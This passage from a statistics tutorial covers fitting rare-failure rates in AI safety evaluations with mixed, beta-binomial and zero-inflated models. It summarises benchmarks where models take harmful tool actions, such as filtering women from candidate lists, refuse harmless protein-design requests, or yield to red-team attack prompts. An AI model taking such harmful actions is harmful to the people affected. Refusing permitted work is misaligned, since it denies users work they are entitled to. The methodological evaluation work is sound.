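If we fit the 40 prompts of the invented evaluation without their family labels, the model has a single random effect. The best fit has a mean log-odds of about −4.3 and a standard deviation of about 2.9. With these values, we expect 68% of prompts to produce no failures in ten responses, which is 27 of the 40, the same number as in the data. A prompt with no failures gets an estimated failure rate of 1.6%, with a 95% interval from practically zero to about 11%. The prompt that failed all ten times gets 91%. The linear model, by contrast, implied that 31%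 of prompts had negative failure rates.

### An integral without a closed form

To fit the model, a program needs the probability of the observed counts for any given μ and σ. We don't know a prompt's log-odds η, so the program has to average over all the values it could have. For a prompt with x failures in ten responses, the likelihood is, up to a constant,

∫ p(η)^x × (1 − p(η))^(10 − x) × φ(η; μ, σ) dη,

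where φ is the Gaussian density. In the linear model, both factors are Gaussian and the integral has a simple formula. A Gaussian density multiplied by powers of a logistic curve has none, so every program approximates.

**Penalized quasi-likelihood** is the oldest of the common methods. It replaces the logistic curve with a straight line around the current estimates, fits a linear mixed model to the result, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This works well when every prompt has many responses and a fairly high failure rate. With few responses per prompt and rare failures, the line approximates the curve poorly, and the estimated variances are usually too small.

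**The Laplace approximation**, the default in lme4, replaces the integrand with a Gaussian curve that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. For a prompt that never fails, the integrand is lopsided, falling steeply toward high failure rates but slowly toward low ones, because ten harmless responses are almost as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.001%. If the log-odds of failure have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, a single response fails with probability 6.8%. The Laplace approximation gives 6.6% for a failure and 95.2% for no failure, which add up to almost 102%.

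**Adaptive quadrature** evaluates the integrand at several points around its peak and takes a weighted sum. With ten or twenty points, it is nearly exact for one random effect. But each further dimension multiplies the number of points, and crossed designs require integrating over all the effects jointly. If 18 models answer the same 141 prompts, the integral has 159 dimensions, which makes quadrature infeasible.

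**Markov chain Monte Carlo** draws thousands of joint values for the effects and the standard deviations instead of computing the integral. Values are drawn in proportion to their probability given the data, and analysts then average over the draws. The method works with crossed effects and carries the uncertainty about the variances into every estimate. However, it needs prior distributions, takes longer, and can fail to converge.

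The choice matters a great deal in the invented data:

| Method | Mean log-odds | Standard deviation | Rate of a typical prompt | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized quasi-likelihood | −2.9 | 1.8 | 5% | 12% |
| Laplace approximation | −5.3 | 3.7 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Numerical integration | −4.3 | 2.9 | 1.3% | 10% |

Here the Laplace approximation overstates the spread, although in other data it can understate it. The average rate barely depends on the fitting method, since 400 responses determine it fairly directly, but the typical prompt's rate varies by a factor of ten between methods. Anyone who publishes a logistic mixed model of rare failures should therefore name the method and, if the default was Laplace, rerun the fit with quadrature or Monte Carlo.

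### The typical prompt and the average rate

The last two columns of the table differ because the logistic curve is not a straight line. With a mean log-odds of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, a prompt at the mean has a failure rate of 1.8%. One standard deviation above the mean, the rate is 11.9%, and one standard deviation below, it is 0.2%. The increase is ten points and the decrease is less than two, so the average over all prompts is well above the rate at the mean. Integrating over the whole distribution gives an average of 6.8%.

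The 1.8% is the conditional rate, which applies when the random effect is zero. It is also the median, since half of the prompts have lower log-odds and therefore lower failure rates. The 6.8% is the marginal rate, and the 2.3% of prompts that fail more than half the time account for about 22% of it.

Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988), in *Models for Longitudinal Data*, gave a handy approximation for getting from one to the other:

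marginal log-odds ≈ conditional log-odds / √(1 + 0.346σ²).

In the example, this gives log-odds of −4/1.544 = −2.59, or 7.0%, close to the exact 6.8%. With several random effects, σ² is the sum of their variances.

A safety report should state the marginal rate as its headline figure. If users send 10,000 requests from the same population of prompts, they should expect about 680 failures. It is easy to report 1.8% by mistake, which implies only 180 failures, because regression output lists the intercept, −4, and converting it directly gives that rate. The conditional rate is still useful as a second figure, since a median far below the average shows that failures are concentrated in a few prompts. The rate for a single family should also be an average, calculated by holding F at the family's estimated value and averaging over P, the differences between prompts within the family.

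Odds ratios come in the same two versions. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 language models 21 office tools and asked them to do something plainly wrong with them, such as filtering women out of a list of job candidates. A judge model marked whether the tool calls pursued the harmful request. They tested each model on 108 scenarios in five languages, both without social pressure and under five kinds of it. They also used two system prompts (the operator's standing instructions), a neutral one and one that told the model to refuse unethical requests.

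Across all models, 2.76% of responses were harmful with the ethical prompt and 13.64% with the neutral one, an odds ratio of about 5.6. The regression in the same paper gives 11.47. Both can be right because the regression has a separate intercept for each model. Its 11.47 is a conditional odds ratio, which estimates how much the neutral prompt multiplies the odds of harm for a given model, while 5.6 is a marginal odds ratio, which compares averages over very different models. Predicting the effect on a particular model requires the conditional ratio, and predicting the total number of harmful actions across this panel requires the marginal one. A gap between a conditional odds ratio from one study and a marginal one from another is therefore not enough to conclude that the effects differ.

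### Two intraclass correlations

On the log-odds scale the variance between seeds doesn't appear as a parameter, so the intraclass correlation needs a substitute for it. The usual one comes from imagining a hidden score for every response, equal to the prompt's log-odds plus random noise, with a failure whenever the score exceeds zero. The model is exactly equivalent to this if the noise follows a logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or 3.29. The latent intraclass correlation is therefore

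σ²/(σ² + 3.29).

It describes hidden scores, which nobody observes. The correlation between the actual ones and zeros is lower, and it also depends on how often failures happen. With a standard deviation of 2 throughout:

| Mean log-odds | Average failure rate | Latent correlation | Correlation of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| −4 | 6.8% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| −7 | 0.6% | 0.55 | 0.08 |

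The latent correlation is better for comparing models that fail at different rates. In the earlier example, where one model fails a tenth as often as another on every prompt, the families' share of the variance on the probability scale fell from 12% to 1%. On the log-odds scale, dividing small rates by ten shifts every prompt down by about 2.3 and leaves the spread, and therefore the latent correlation, nearly unchanged.

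Calculating design effects and standard errors requires the correlation of outcomes, not the latent correlation. In the fit to the 40 invented prompts, the latent correlation is 0.72 and the correlation of outcomes is 0.44, close to the 0.46 from the analysis of variance. Putting 0.72 into the formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ would overstate the design effect.

It isn't always clear which of the two a published figure is. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each, and recorded refusals. The prompts fall into three tiers of biological risk, from harmless to dual-use, so a refusal can be a mistake. Their supplement gives a between-prompt variance of 0.405 "on the log-odds scale" and an intraclass correlation of about 0.022. The latent formula would give 0.405/(0.405 + 3.29) = 0.11, about five times the reported value.

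The supplement gives no formula for the correlation, but it describes 0.022 as a share of "total outcome variance", which suggests the other scale. That figure is too low if it refers to the raw outcomes. Refusal rates in the three tiers were 20.0%, 33.6% and 41.8%, and these differences alone account for 3.7% of the variance. Each prompt belongs to one tier, so differences between prompts must account for at least that much. The 0.022 is probably a share of the variance left after the regression adjusts for tier and type of task.

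Weidener and colleagues cite the low correlation (0.022) as a reason to use clustered standard errors instead of a full mixed model. The correlation still matters because the main regression has about 90 responses per prompt (18 models with five responses each), which gives a design effect of 1 + 89 × 0.022, or about 3, for the overall refusal rate.

Clustering by model mattered more for their main finding, that Anthropic's models refuse far more often than the others, with an odds ratio of 21. The 95% interval runs from 14.6 to 30.3 when standard errors are clustered by prompt, and from 5.7 to 77.6 when they are clustered by model. The second interval is the relevant one because the comparison rests on four Anthropic models and 14 others, however many responses each gives. A Bayesian mixed model in the same paper estimated the variance at 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts. The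 estimate for prompts is also twice the supplement's figure.

The odds ratio of 21 is marginal. With random-effect variances of 2.70 and 0.85, the approximation of Zeger, Liang and Albert suggests a conditional odds ratio of around 94. The published refusal rates support this order of magnitude. The mean log-odds of refusal is 4.4 higher for the four Anthropic models than for the other 14, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 84.

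### Models and prompts that never fail

Three of the 30 models in *Lumen-bench*, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, took no harmful action in 6,480 cases each. A regression with a separate fixed intercept for each model cannot give them finite estimates. The log-odds of a rate of zero are minus infinity, so lowering the intercept always improves the fit for these models. Statisticians call this separation. Bonás and colleagues left the three models out of the regression, leaving 174,928 responses from 27 models.

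Excluding the three models that never failed loses no information about the effect of the neutral prompt, because a model with no failures under either prompt is compatible with any odds ratio. However, the regression can't estimate failure rates for these three models or rank them, and any average over the remaining 27 is too high for the full panel. Across those 27 models, 9.1% of responses were harmful, compared with 8.2% across all 30.

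Separation also occurs when a model refuses every time. In *RefusalBench*, the Anthropic models refused every dual-use prompt, so Weidener and colleagues repeated their regression without that tier, and the odds ratio fell from 21 to 13. The same models also refused all 60 requests to stabilize a harmless human protein, which came from only three prompts, and the paper lists that effect as not estimable.

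There are several ways to keep such groups in the analysis, and each adds information that the group's own data lack.

The crudest correction is to add half a failure and half a success to the counts. A model with no failures in 6,480 responses then has an estimated failure rate of 0.008%. Firth's penalty, which the statistician David Firth proposed in 1993, extends this idea to regressions with many predictors. It adds a term to the likelihood that keeps the coefficients finite.

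These corrections can determine most of a result. In a supplementary analysis, Bonás and colleagues compared Hindi with English for each model, adding 0.5 to all four counts whenever one was zero. A model with no failures in either language then gets an odds ratio of 1, whatever its true pattern. This happened to three of the six models in the most expensive tier, so the tier's combined odds ratio of 0.80, with an interval from 0.19 to 3.36, is partly an average of values produced by the correction. They warn that sparse events limit precision there.

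Random effects use the other groups to supply the missing information. The 27 models with failures have a mean log-odds of about −3.7 and a standard deviation of about 2.1. If we assume that the three models with no failures come from this Gaussian distribution and treat their 6,480 cases as independent, each gets an estimated rate of 0.018%. Including these three in the fit would widen the distribution and lower the estimate somewhat. The difference between 0.008% and 0.018% is unimportant for most purposes, but over ten million requests it means 1,800 harmful actions instead of 800.

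The third option is a weak prior on each group's log-odds. How much it matters depends on how much data the group has. This table shows three Gaussian priors applied to a prompt with no failures in ten responses:

| Prior for the prompt's log-odds | Mean estimate | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2.5 | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Mean −4.3, standard deviation 2.9 (from the 40 prompts) | 1.6% | 0.4% |

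The second prior strongly favors extreme failure rates, even though it looks the vaguest. Its standard deviation of 10 in the log-odds puts about 65% of prompts below 1% or above 99%, and ten harmless responses rule out the upper end. The median estimate after only those ten responses is about one failure in 5,000. The third prior has the advantage of being based on relevant data, but only if the prompt is comparable to the other 39. It also assumes a Gaussian shape, which is doubtful if some prompts have practically no chance of producing a failure. Under all three priors, the data rule out high failure rates, but the estimate's position within the range below about 10% depends on the prior.

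### Priors for standard deviations

A Bayesian mixed model also needs a prior for the standard deviation of each random effect. For a long time, analysts usually gave the variance an inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to a tiny number such as 0.001, and thought this added no information. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed with an example that this prior can cause serious problems. When the groups are few or differ little, the data allow a variance close to zero, so the result depends on which tiny number the analyst picked.

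Gelman suggested a uniform prior on the standard deviation itself, or a half-t distribution when there are few groups. The half-t is the positive half of a bell curve with heavy tails. Its best-known version, the half-Cauchy, has especially heavy tails. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, recommended it as the default in place of the inverse-gamma. Advice has since moved toward tighter priors. A post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favors the positive half of a standard Gaussian.

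That recommendation may be too tight for safety data. A half-Gaussian with scale 1 gives a probability of only 0.4% to standard deviations above 2.9, the value estimated for the 40 invented prompts, so it nearly rules out prompts that differ as much as these do. A half-Cauchy with scale 2.5 is too loose. It puts half of its probability above 2.5 and about 16% above 10, where most prompts fail almost always or almost never. A half-Gaussian with a scale of 2 or 3 seems a reasonable compromise for prompts, and evaluators can check it by simulating failure rates from the prior before they look at any data.

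The choice of prior also depends on which error would be worse. According to *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), a prior that favors small variances can be an advantage when wrongly inferring large differences between groups would have serious consequences. In a safety evaluation, missing large differences is usually worse, because underestimating the variance between families pulls the estimate for the most dangerous family too far toward the average.

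When there are few groups, maximum likelihood often estimates the between-group standard deviation as exactly zero. To prevent this, Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, proposed adding the logarithm of that standard deviation to the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to a gamma prior with shape 2 and a very small rate. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the estimate can't be zero, but the penalty is too weak to matter when the data clearly show differences between groups. When the ordinary estimate is zero, the corrected one is typically about one standard error above zero.

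Without the penalty, families A to F in the invented data all got an estimate of 3.7% because the estimated variance between them was zero. With the penalty, still on the failure-rate scale, the estimated standard deviation between them is 3.5 percentage points and the shrinkage factor is 0.43. Family A's estimate becomes 2.1% and family F's becomes 6.4%. These estimates are more believable than six identical ones, although the difference between them comes from the penalty rather than the data.

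### Three to five groups

No prior or penalty can make up for having only a few groups. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied how the wording of instructions to red-teamers changes what they find. They had a language model rewrite five real instruction texts for three domains of harm and three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An attacker model wrote 100 attack prompts for each version, and the researchers sent every prompt to five open-weight models. A judge model rated each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

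Their logistic mixed model has random intercepts for the target model, the harm domain and the instruction text. The intervals in this table come from a textbook formula for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from so few Gaussian values, not from their analysis. They would be this wide even if each value were known exactly.

| Random effect | Groups | Estimated variance | Rough 95% interval |
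|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 5 | 0.074 | 0.03 to 0.6 |
| Harm domain | 3 | 0.046 | 0.01 to 1.8 |
| Instruction text | 5 | 0.021 | 0.006 to 0.8 |

The last interval is wider than expected for five groups because two of the regression's predictors, whether the text contains examples and whether it defines harm, vary only between texts. They use up two of the four degrees of freedom.

Feffer and colleagues estimate that a shift of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 1.31 for the target model and by 1.24 for the domain. They conclude that the choice of domain matters nearly as much as the choice of model. The intervals are far too wide to support that comparison, and one of their follow-up analyses contradicts it. When they added a sixth target, a proprietary frontier model with much stronger defenses, the variance between models rose from 0.074 to 3.035,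 which means that a shift of one standard deviation for the target model multiplies the odds by 5.7.

The sixth value lies far outside the rough interval, which assumed that all models come from one Gaussian population. The first five models had licenses that permit this kind of attack, and most were small, so they are weak evidence about models in general. The same exchangeability problem arises when evaluators pool plain requests with jailbreaks.

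The variance between instruction texts was also unstable. With a stronger attacker it was 0.207, ten times as large, and the effects of examples and of harm definitions lost their statistical significance (p = 0.083 and p = 0.182). Feffer and colleagues attributed this to overlap between these predictors and the random intercept for the text. When they removed the intercept, both p-values fell below 0.001. But the intercept was needed, because the comparison rests on only five texts, two with examples and three without. Without the intercept, the regression treats some 15,800 responses as independent evidence about the effect of examples. The larger p-values are therefore more trustworthy. The effects of domain and level of detail are better supported, because the researchers varied both within every text.

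With three to five groups, it is usually better to use fixed effects, as for tasks, and report each group separately. If an analyst still wants to estimate the between-group variance, perhaps to predict results for a new model, the estimate will depend heavily on the prior, so the report should show the result under at least two priors.

The design also doesn't show how much of the remaining variation comes from prompts and how much from seeds. Each attack drew one response from each target, and the regression has no random effect for the attack prompt. Adding one could have shown whether some attacks work better than others against all five targets, but not how reliably an attack works against a particular target, because the researchers didn't repeat any attack on the same target. They also fixed the random seeds and mostly set the temperature to zero, which suppresses seed variation instead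 of measuring it.

This limit is stricter for yes-or-no outcomes than for continuous ones. A population of prompts whose log-odds of failure have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2 produces failures in 6.8% of responses. So does a population in which every prompt has log-odds of −2.6. With only one response per prompt, we can't distinguish the two populations, however many prompts we sample. With a second response to some of the prompts, we could, because a prompt that has failed once fails again about 30% of the time in the first population but only 6.8% of the time in the second.

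## Distributions for prompts that never fail and prompts that often fail

A logistic mixed model keeps every failure rate between 0% and 100%, but it assumes that the prompts' log-odds follow a Gaussian distribution. Most prompts then lie near the middle of that distribution, and extreme ones become steadily rarer. But a language model may almost always refuse most prompts and almost always comply with a few, with little in between.

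The clearest evidence comes from capability tests. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times per model. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, though the low temperature they used may partly explain this. The UK AI Security Institute also found two clusters in models' success rates on GAIA, a test of AI agents.

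### A Gaussian curve fitted to two clusters

Suppose that 80% of prompts never fail and the other 20% fail half the time, so the average failure rate is 10%. If an evaluator draws ten responses per prompt, a Gaussian distribution of log-odds with a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 6 reproduces the average failure rate and the share of prompts with no failures in ten responses. But it misrepresents the prompts that often fail. It implies that 4.5% of prompts fail more than 90% of the time, when none do, and that only 2% have a failure rate between 40% and 60%, when 20% do.

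The standard deviation is so large because prompts that never fail have log-odds of minus infinity, and the curve has to stretch toward them. It also depends on the number of responses per prompt. With 100 responses instead of ten, it would have to be about 12 to reproduce the same two figures, although the prompts haven't changed and the average stays at 10%. The tail is the least reliable part of the fit, but it is the part an evaluator looking for dangerous prompts needs most.

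An analyst can catch this kind of misfit by simulating counts from the fitted model and comparing them with the real counts. Here the real data would contain many prompts with four to six failures in ten, but the simulated data would contain few.

Ignoring the clusters altogether can be worse. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) reports that when groups of language models voted on a judgment, the distribution of the number of correct votes peaked at both ends of its range, because the models tended to be right or wrong together. A binomial model with a single accuracy predicted that the error rate would keep falling as groups grew, but the actual rate stayed about the same.

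### Which results survive a wrong shape

Statisticians have argued for decades about how much the shape of the random effects matters. McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, reviewed the theory and simulations and concluded that it often matters little. Their answer depends on what the analyst wants to estimate:

| Quantity | Effect of assuming the wrong shape |
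|---|---|
| Effect of a condition that varies within a group | Almost none |
| Effect of a condition that varies between groups | Little bias, some loss of precision in extreme cases |
| Variance of the random effects | Bias of 15% or less in the studies reviewed, but few studies exist |
| Intercept | Moderate to large bias, 20% or more in some cases |
| Average error of the predicted group effects | Usually a modest increase |
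| Shape of the predicted group effects | Follows the assumed distribution, not the true one |

In a safety test, each prompt is a group. If evaluators send every prompt with and without a new safety instruction, the estimated effect of the instruction should still be accurate even if the prompts' log-odds of failure aren't Gaussian, but the estimated failure rate of a typical prompt, which comes from the intercept, may be inaccurate.

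Analysts often check the Gaussian assumption by plotting the predicted random effects, but the assumption itself tends to make those predictions look Gaussian.

McCulloch and Neuhaus illustrate this with yearly blood pressure readings from 1,378 women. They fitted the same logistic model with four different distributions for the differences between women. The effect of each additional year on the log-odds of high blood pressure was between 0.84 and 0.87 every time. The standard deviation between women varied more, from about 1.6 with the Gaussian distribution to 1.3 with a three-point distribution that fitted better. The Gaussian variance is nearly 70% larger, so their conclusion that the variance is fairly robust may be too optimistic for data like these.

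Their main exception is a true distribution with only two values, where several studies found that assuming a Gaussian clearly reduced accuracy. A population of prompts that either never fail or often fail is close to that case. Their results therefore support using a logistic mixed model to compare conditions, but give much less support to its estimates of how many prompts are dangerous.

### The beta-binomial model

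The beta-binomial model drops the log-odds scale and describes the failure rates themselves. It assumes that each group's failure rate θ comes from a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1).

The Beta distribution's parameters, α and β, are positive. Its mean is α/(α + β), and two responses from the same group have a correlation of 1/(α + β + 1). If α is below 1, the density rises steeply as the failure rate approaches 0, and if β is also below 1, the density rises near 1 as well. The model can therefore represent one cluster of groups that almost never fail and another of groups that almost always fail. When Zhou and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution to their programming results, both parameters were far below 1.

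Given θ, the number of failures x in n responses is binomial. Multiplying the binomial probability by the Beta density gives another Beta density, so the updated distribution of θ is simply

Beta(α + x, β + n − x).

In effect, α and β act as failures and harmless responses that the evaluator had already seen. The mean of the updated distribution is (α + x)/(α + β + n), which we can rewrite as

w × (x/n) + (1 − w) × α/(α + β), where w = n/(n + α + β).

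This is the same linear partial pooling as in the linear mixed model, with w as the shrinkage factor.

Fitting is also easier than in the logistic model, because the average over θ has an exact formula. The probability of x failures in n responses is

(n choose x) × B(α + x, β + n − x) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, which most statistical software can compute. Maximum likelihood picks the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, with no need for a Laplace approximation or quadrature.

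The analysis of variance gave a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.0109 for the eight families' failure rates. The Beta distribution with the same mean and variance is Beta(0.72, 6.52). Because responses cluster within prompts, a family's 50 responses count on average as about 10.7 independent ones. We therefore enter family A as 0 failures in 10.7 and family H as 4.3 failures in 10.7.

Family A's updated distribution is Beta(0.72, 17.2), with a mean of 4.0%, and family H's mean is 27.9%. Both means are the same as before, but the uncertainty around them is more believable. Family A's 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 17%, whereas the Gaussian interval started at −9%, an impossible failure rate. The Gaussian model gave both families a standard deviation of 6.6 points. The beta-binomial model gives 4.5 points for A and 10.3 for H, because failure rates near zero have less room to vary.

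We can also use it for two estimates to which the Gaussian model was poorly suited. The probability that family F's failure rate exceeds 15% is just over 20%, instead of 23%, so F would still narrowly qualify for flagging if a missed hazard were four times as bad as a false alarm. An untested family from the same population would have a 95% chance of a failure rate between about 0.1% and 38%, if we ignore the considerable uncertainty in α and β.

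The 10.7 is a makeshift correction, though, because it assumes the same degree of clustering in every family. The exact formulas work for only one level of grouping, so a model with separate Beta distributions for families and for prompts within them would need numerical methods, as the logistic model does.

### Overdispersion in repeated agent runs

Analysts can also combine the two approaches, using a logistic regression to predict the mean of each group's Beta distribution. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper by Buran and Čadek, does this for repeated runs of AI agents. It starts from the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of success equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, and lets the success probability for each pair of agent and task vary around the model's prediction. The parameter κ = α + β controls this variation, with smaller values allowing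 larger deviations.

Counts that vary more than a binomial model allows are called overdispersed. Buran and Čadek found strong overdispersion on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. Adding κ barely changed the agents' ranking (the correlation between the rankings was at least 0.995), but it showed that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty. This affects any claim that one agent is better than another.

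*HoF-Bench* (2026), a related study, found the same pattern. It had ten models search for 95 known software vulnerabilities, four times each, and compared how well the two kinds of statistical model predicted held-out results. The beta-binomial model predicted them better by 155 points on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 21.

Overdispersion can have at least two causes. An agent may be unusually good or bad at a particular task, or its runs may share some disturbance, such as a faulty server. Evaluators cannot distinguish these causes if they make all the runs at one time. If they repeated the runs on another day, only the first would persist.

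Both studies concern capabilities. A safety evaluator should expect similar problems with plain binomial intervals but would have to estimate κ from safety data, because harmful responses may cluster more or less strongly than correct answers.

### At least one failure in many tries

A small failure rate can matter a lot when users can send the same prompt thousands of times. The chance that a prompt with failure rate θ produces at least one failure in N tries is 1 − (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the distribution of θ gives the expected share of prompts that fail at least once.

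Using the average failure rate in place of the distribution gives an answer that is too high, as *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) notes for repeated attempts at reasoning problems. The tries are partly wasted on prompts that have already failed, while prompts with very low rates hold out. Under a Beta distribution, the share of prompts that still have no failure is B(α, β + N)/B(α, β). For large N this is close to C/N^α, so the share with at least one failure approaches

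1 − C/N^α, where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

After N tries, the prompts without a failure are mostly those with failure rates below about 1/N. For small x, the share of prompts with a rate below x is proportional to x^α, and setting x to 1/N gives the N^α in the law's denominator. How the curve approaches 100% therefore depends almost entirely on the prompts with the lowest failure rates.

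In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this law into a forecasting method called SABER. They estimate α by beta-binomial maximum likelihood from n tries per prompt. To predict the share of prompts without a failure after N tries, they multiply the observed share without one after n tries by (n/N)^α. Using the observed share makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in β and to imperfect fit of the Beta distribution.

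They tested the method on 159 harmful requests in 12 setups, which combined three ways of producing prompts, two target models and two judges. Each setup had 10,000 tries per request, so they could draw a small sample, make a forecast and check it against the rest. From 100 tries per request, they forecast the share of requests with at least one failure in 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

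The baseline method used each request's observed failure rate as its true rate and had an average error of 12.04 points. It did badly because it assumed that a request with no failures in 100 tries would never fail, which made most of its forecasts too low. SABER's errors also tended to be underestimates, which are more worrying than overestimates in a safety forecast. The largest was about 6 points.

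The Beta distribution passed goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the 12 setups. In the other three, the test results were borderline or too many requests had rates near 0% or 100%. The forecasts stayed fairly accurate in those setups, but they were tested only for a tenfold increase in tries. A distribution that is good enough for that may not be good enough for a ten-thousandfold increase.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also recommend a beta-binomial likelihood for such forecasts. They object to the earlier method of fitting a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes. The points on the curve aren't independent, because they all come from the same data, and they have unequal variances. The curve may also become straight only at values of N far beyond those observed. Their method gives more tries to prompts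 that have rarely or never produced the outcome, since those prompts determine the forecast. The beta-binomial likelihood can handle the resulting unequal numbers of tries.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead uses extreme-value distributions, which describe the largest values in a sample. It uses the prompts most likely to produce a behavior to forecast how the risk of that behavior grows with deployment. This method suits cases where users keep sending new prompts rather than repeating the same ones.

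### A share of prompts that can never fail

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues use Beta(0.4, 4), which has an average failure rate of 9% and a C of about 1.69. The table shows the expected share of prompts with at least one failure under this distribution and two alternatives.

| Tries per prompt | Every prompt fails 9% of the time | Beta(0.4, 4) | 30% never fail, the rest follow Beta(0.4, 4) |
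|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 28% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% | 52% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89% | 63% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 96% | 67% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 70% |

A Beta distribution gives no prompt a failure rate of exactly zero, so its curve must eventually reach 100%. The curve in the last column can never exceed 70%, however many tries there are. Feng and colleagues describe this extension in an appendix and suggest that safety filters or hard refusals could block some requests on every try.

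Statisticians call such a model zero-inflated, because it produces more zeros than the basic distribution. *A hybrid model for zero-inflated proportion data* (2026) describes the binomial version, which goes back to Hall (2000). With some probability, a group can only produce zeros, and otherwise its count is binomial. A group without failures may therefore be a "structural" zero, which could never have failed, or one that could have failed but didn't. A hurdle model instead uses one regression to predict whether a group has any failures and another to predict how many it has if it does. A zero-inflated model fits the safety question better, because it allows for the possibility that a prompt with no failures in ten tries may still fail later.

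The counts alone can't establish that a zero is structural. A prompt that fails once in a million tries has a 99.9% chance of producing no failures in 1,000, so its results look just like those of a prompt that never fails. More prompts of the same kind don't help. The invented data show how much this uncertainty matters. Three very different distributions for the 40 prompts all have an average failure rate of about 10% or 11%, and all come close to the observed 67.5% of prompts with no failures in ten tries:

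| Distribution of the prompts' failure rates | No failures in 10 tries | At least one failure in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian log-odds, mean −4.3, standard deviation 2.9 | 68% | 84% |
| Beta(0.15, 1.21) | 68% | 65% |
| Half never fail, the rest follow Beta(0.5, 2) | 69% | 48% |

The Beta distribution in the second row is the maximum-likelihood fit. It makes the 40 counts only a little over twice as probable as the third distribution does. This is very weak evidence against there being a large group of prompts that never fail. Yet the forecasts for 1,000 tries range from 48% to 84%.

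*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If evaluators draw n responses per prompt, the distribution of counts determines only the first n moments of the failure rate θ, which are the averages of θ, θ², ..., θ^n across prompts. The chance of at least one failure in N responses depends on the first N moments. When N is larger than n, many distributions usually fit the counts equally well but give different forecasts of that chance. More responses per prompt would resolve this, but even an unlimited number of prompts would not.

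They measured this limit on public data with 10,000 attempts at each mathematics or programming problem, where the outcome was a correct solution. For Llama 3 70B on the MATH benchmark, about 3.1% of problems were still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If evaluators had made only 16 attempts per problem, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0.003% to 7.6%, even with unlimited problems. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to between 3.1% and 3.2%. A moderate increase in attempts can therefore remove most of the ambiguity.

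Choosing a Beta distribution makes the ambiguity harder to see but does not resolve it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one problem out of 127 had a success rate of 0.13%, while all the others were above 20%. A Beta distribution fitted to these results gave almost no probability to a success rate that low. Its forecast of the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was more than 85 times too low, even compared with the lower end of the plausible range.

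The opposite difficulty arose with CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems. The model never solved 87 of the 140 problems in 10,000 attempts, but that doesn't show which of the 87 are impossible for it. If we treat them all as impossible, 71% of the problems remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Adding half a success and half a failure to each problem's count lowers this to 68%.

A more flexible distribution helps when the data contain enough information to fit it. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit mixtures of up to four Beta distributions, using a criterion that penalizes extra components. They used five attempts per question to predict two measures of success over 60 attempts. Their average error was 4.8 points on a set of 30 mathematics questions, compared with 12.9 for the raw success rates, and 1.4 points on 3,600 science questions,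 compared with 13.7. But the criterion selected a single Beta distribution in every science fit, so the improvement on those questions came from pooling them, not from modeling separate clusters. Direct estimates were more accurate when evaluators had already made as many attempts as the forecast required.

An evaluator who must forecast failures over far more tries than were run could report the forecast under at least two distributions, one that includes a share of prompts that never fail and one that doesn't. If the difference would change a decision, the evaluator should next sample responses to the prompts that have not failed so far. A claim that a prompt can never fail needs evidence other than the failure counts, such as the presence of a filter that blocks the request before it reaches the model.

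## How much prompts, seeds and judges each contribute

So far, a repeated response has meant a new random sample from one fixed model. Researchers also use "seed" for other things, and a standard error that accounts for variation from one kind of seed may omit variation from another that matters more. The judge adds its own variation and can also be wrong in the same direction every time.

### Four kinds of repetition

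Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining turns a large body of text into a base model, and post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both stages involve chance, so there are at least four ways to repeat a safety test:

| What changes | What stays the same | What the repeats measure |
|---|---|---|
| The sampling seed, which sets the random choice of words | The model, prompt and temperature | How often this model fails on this prompt |
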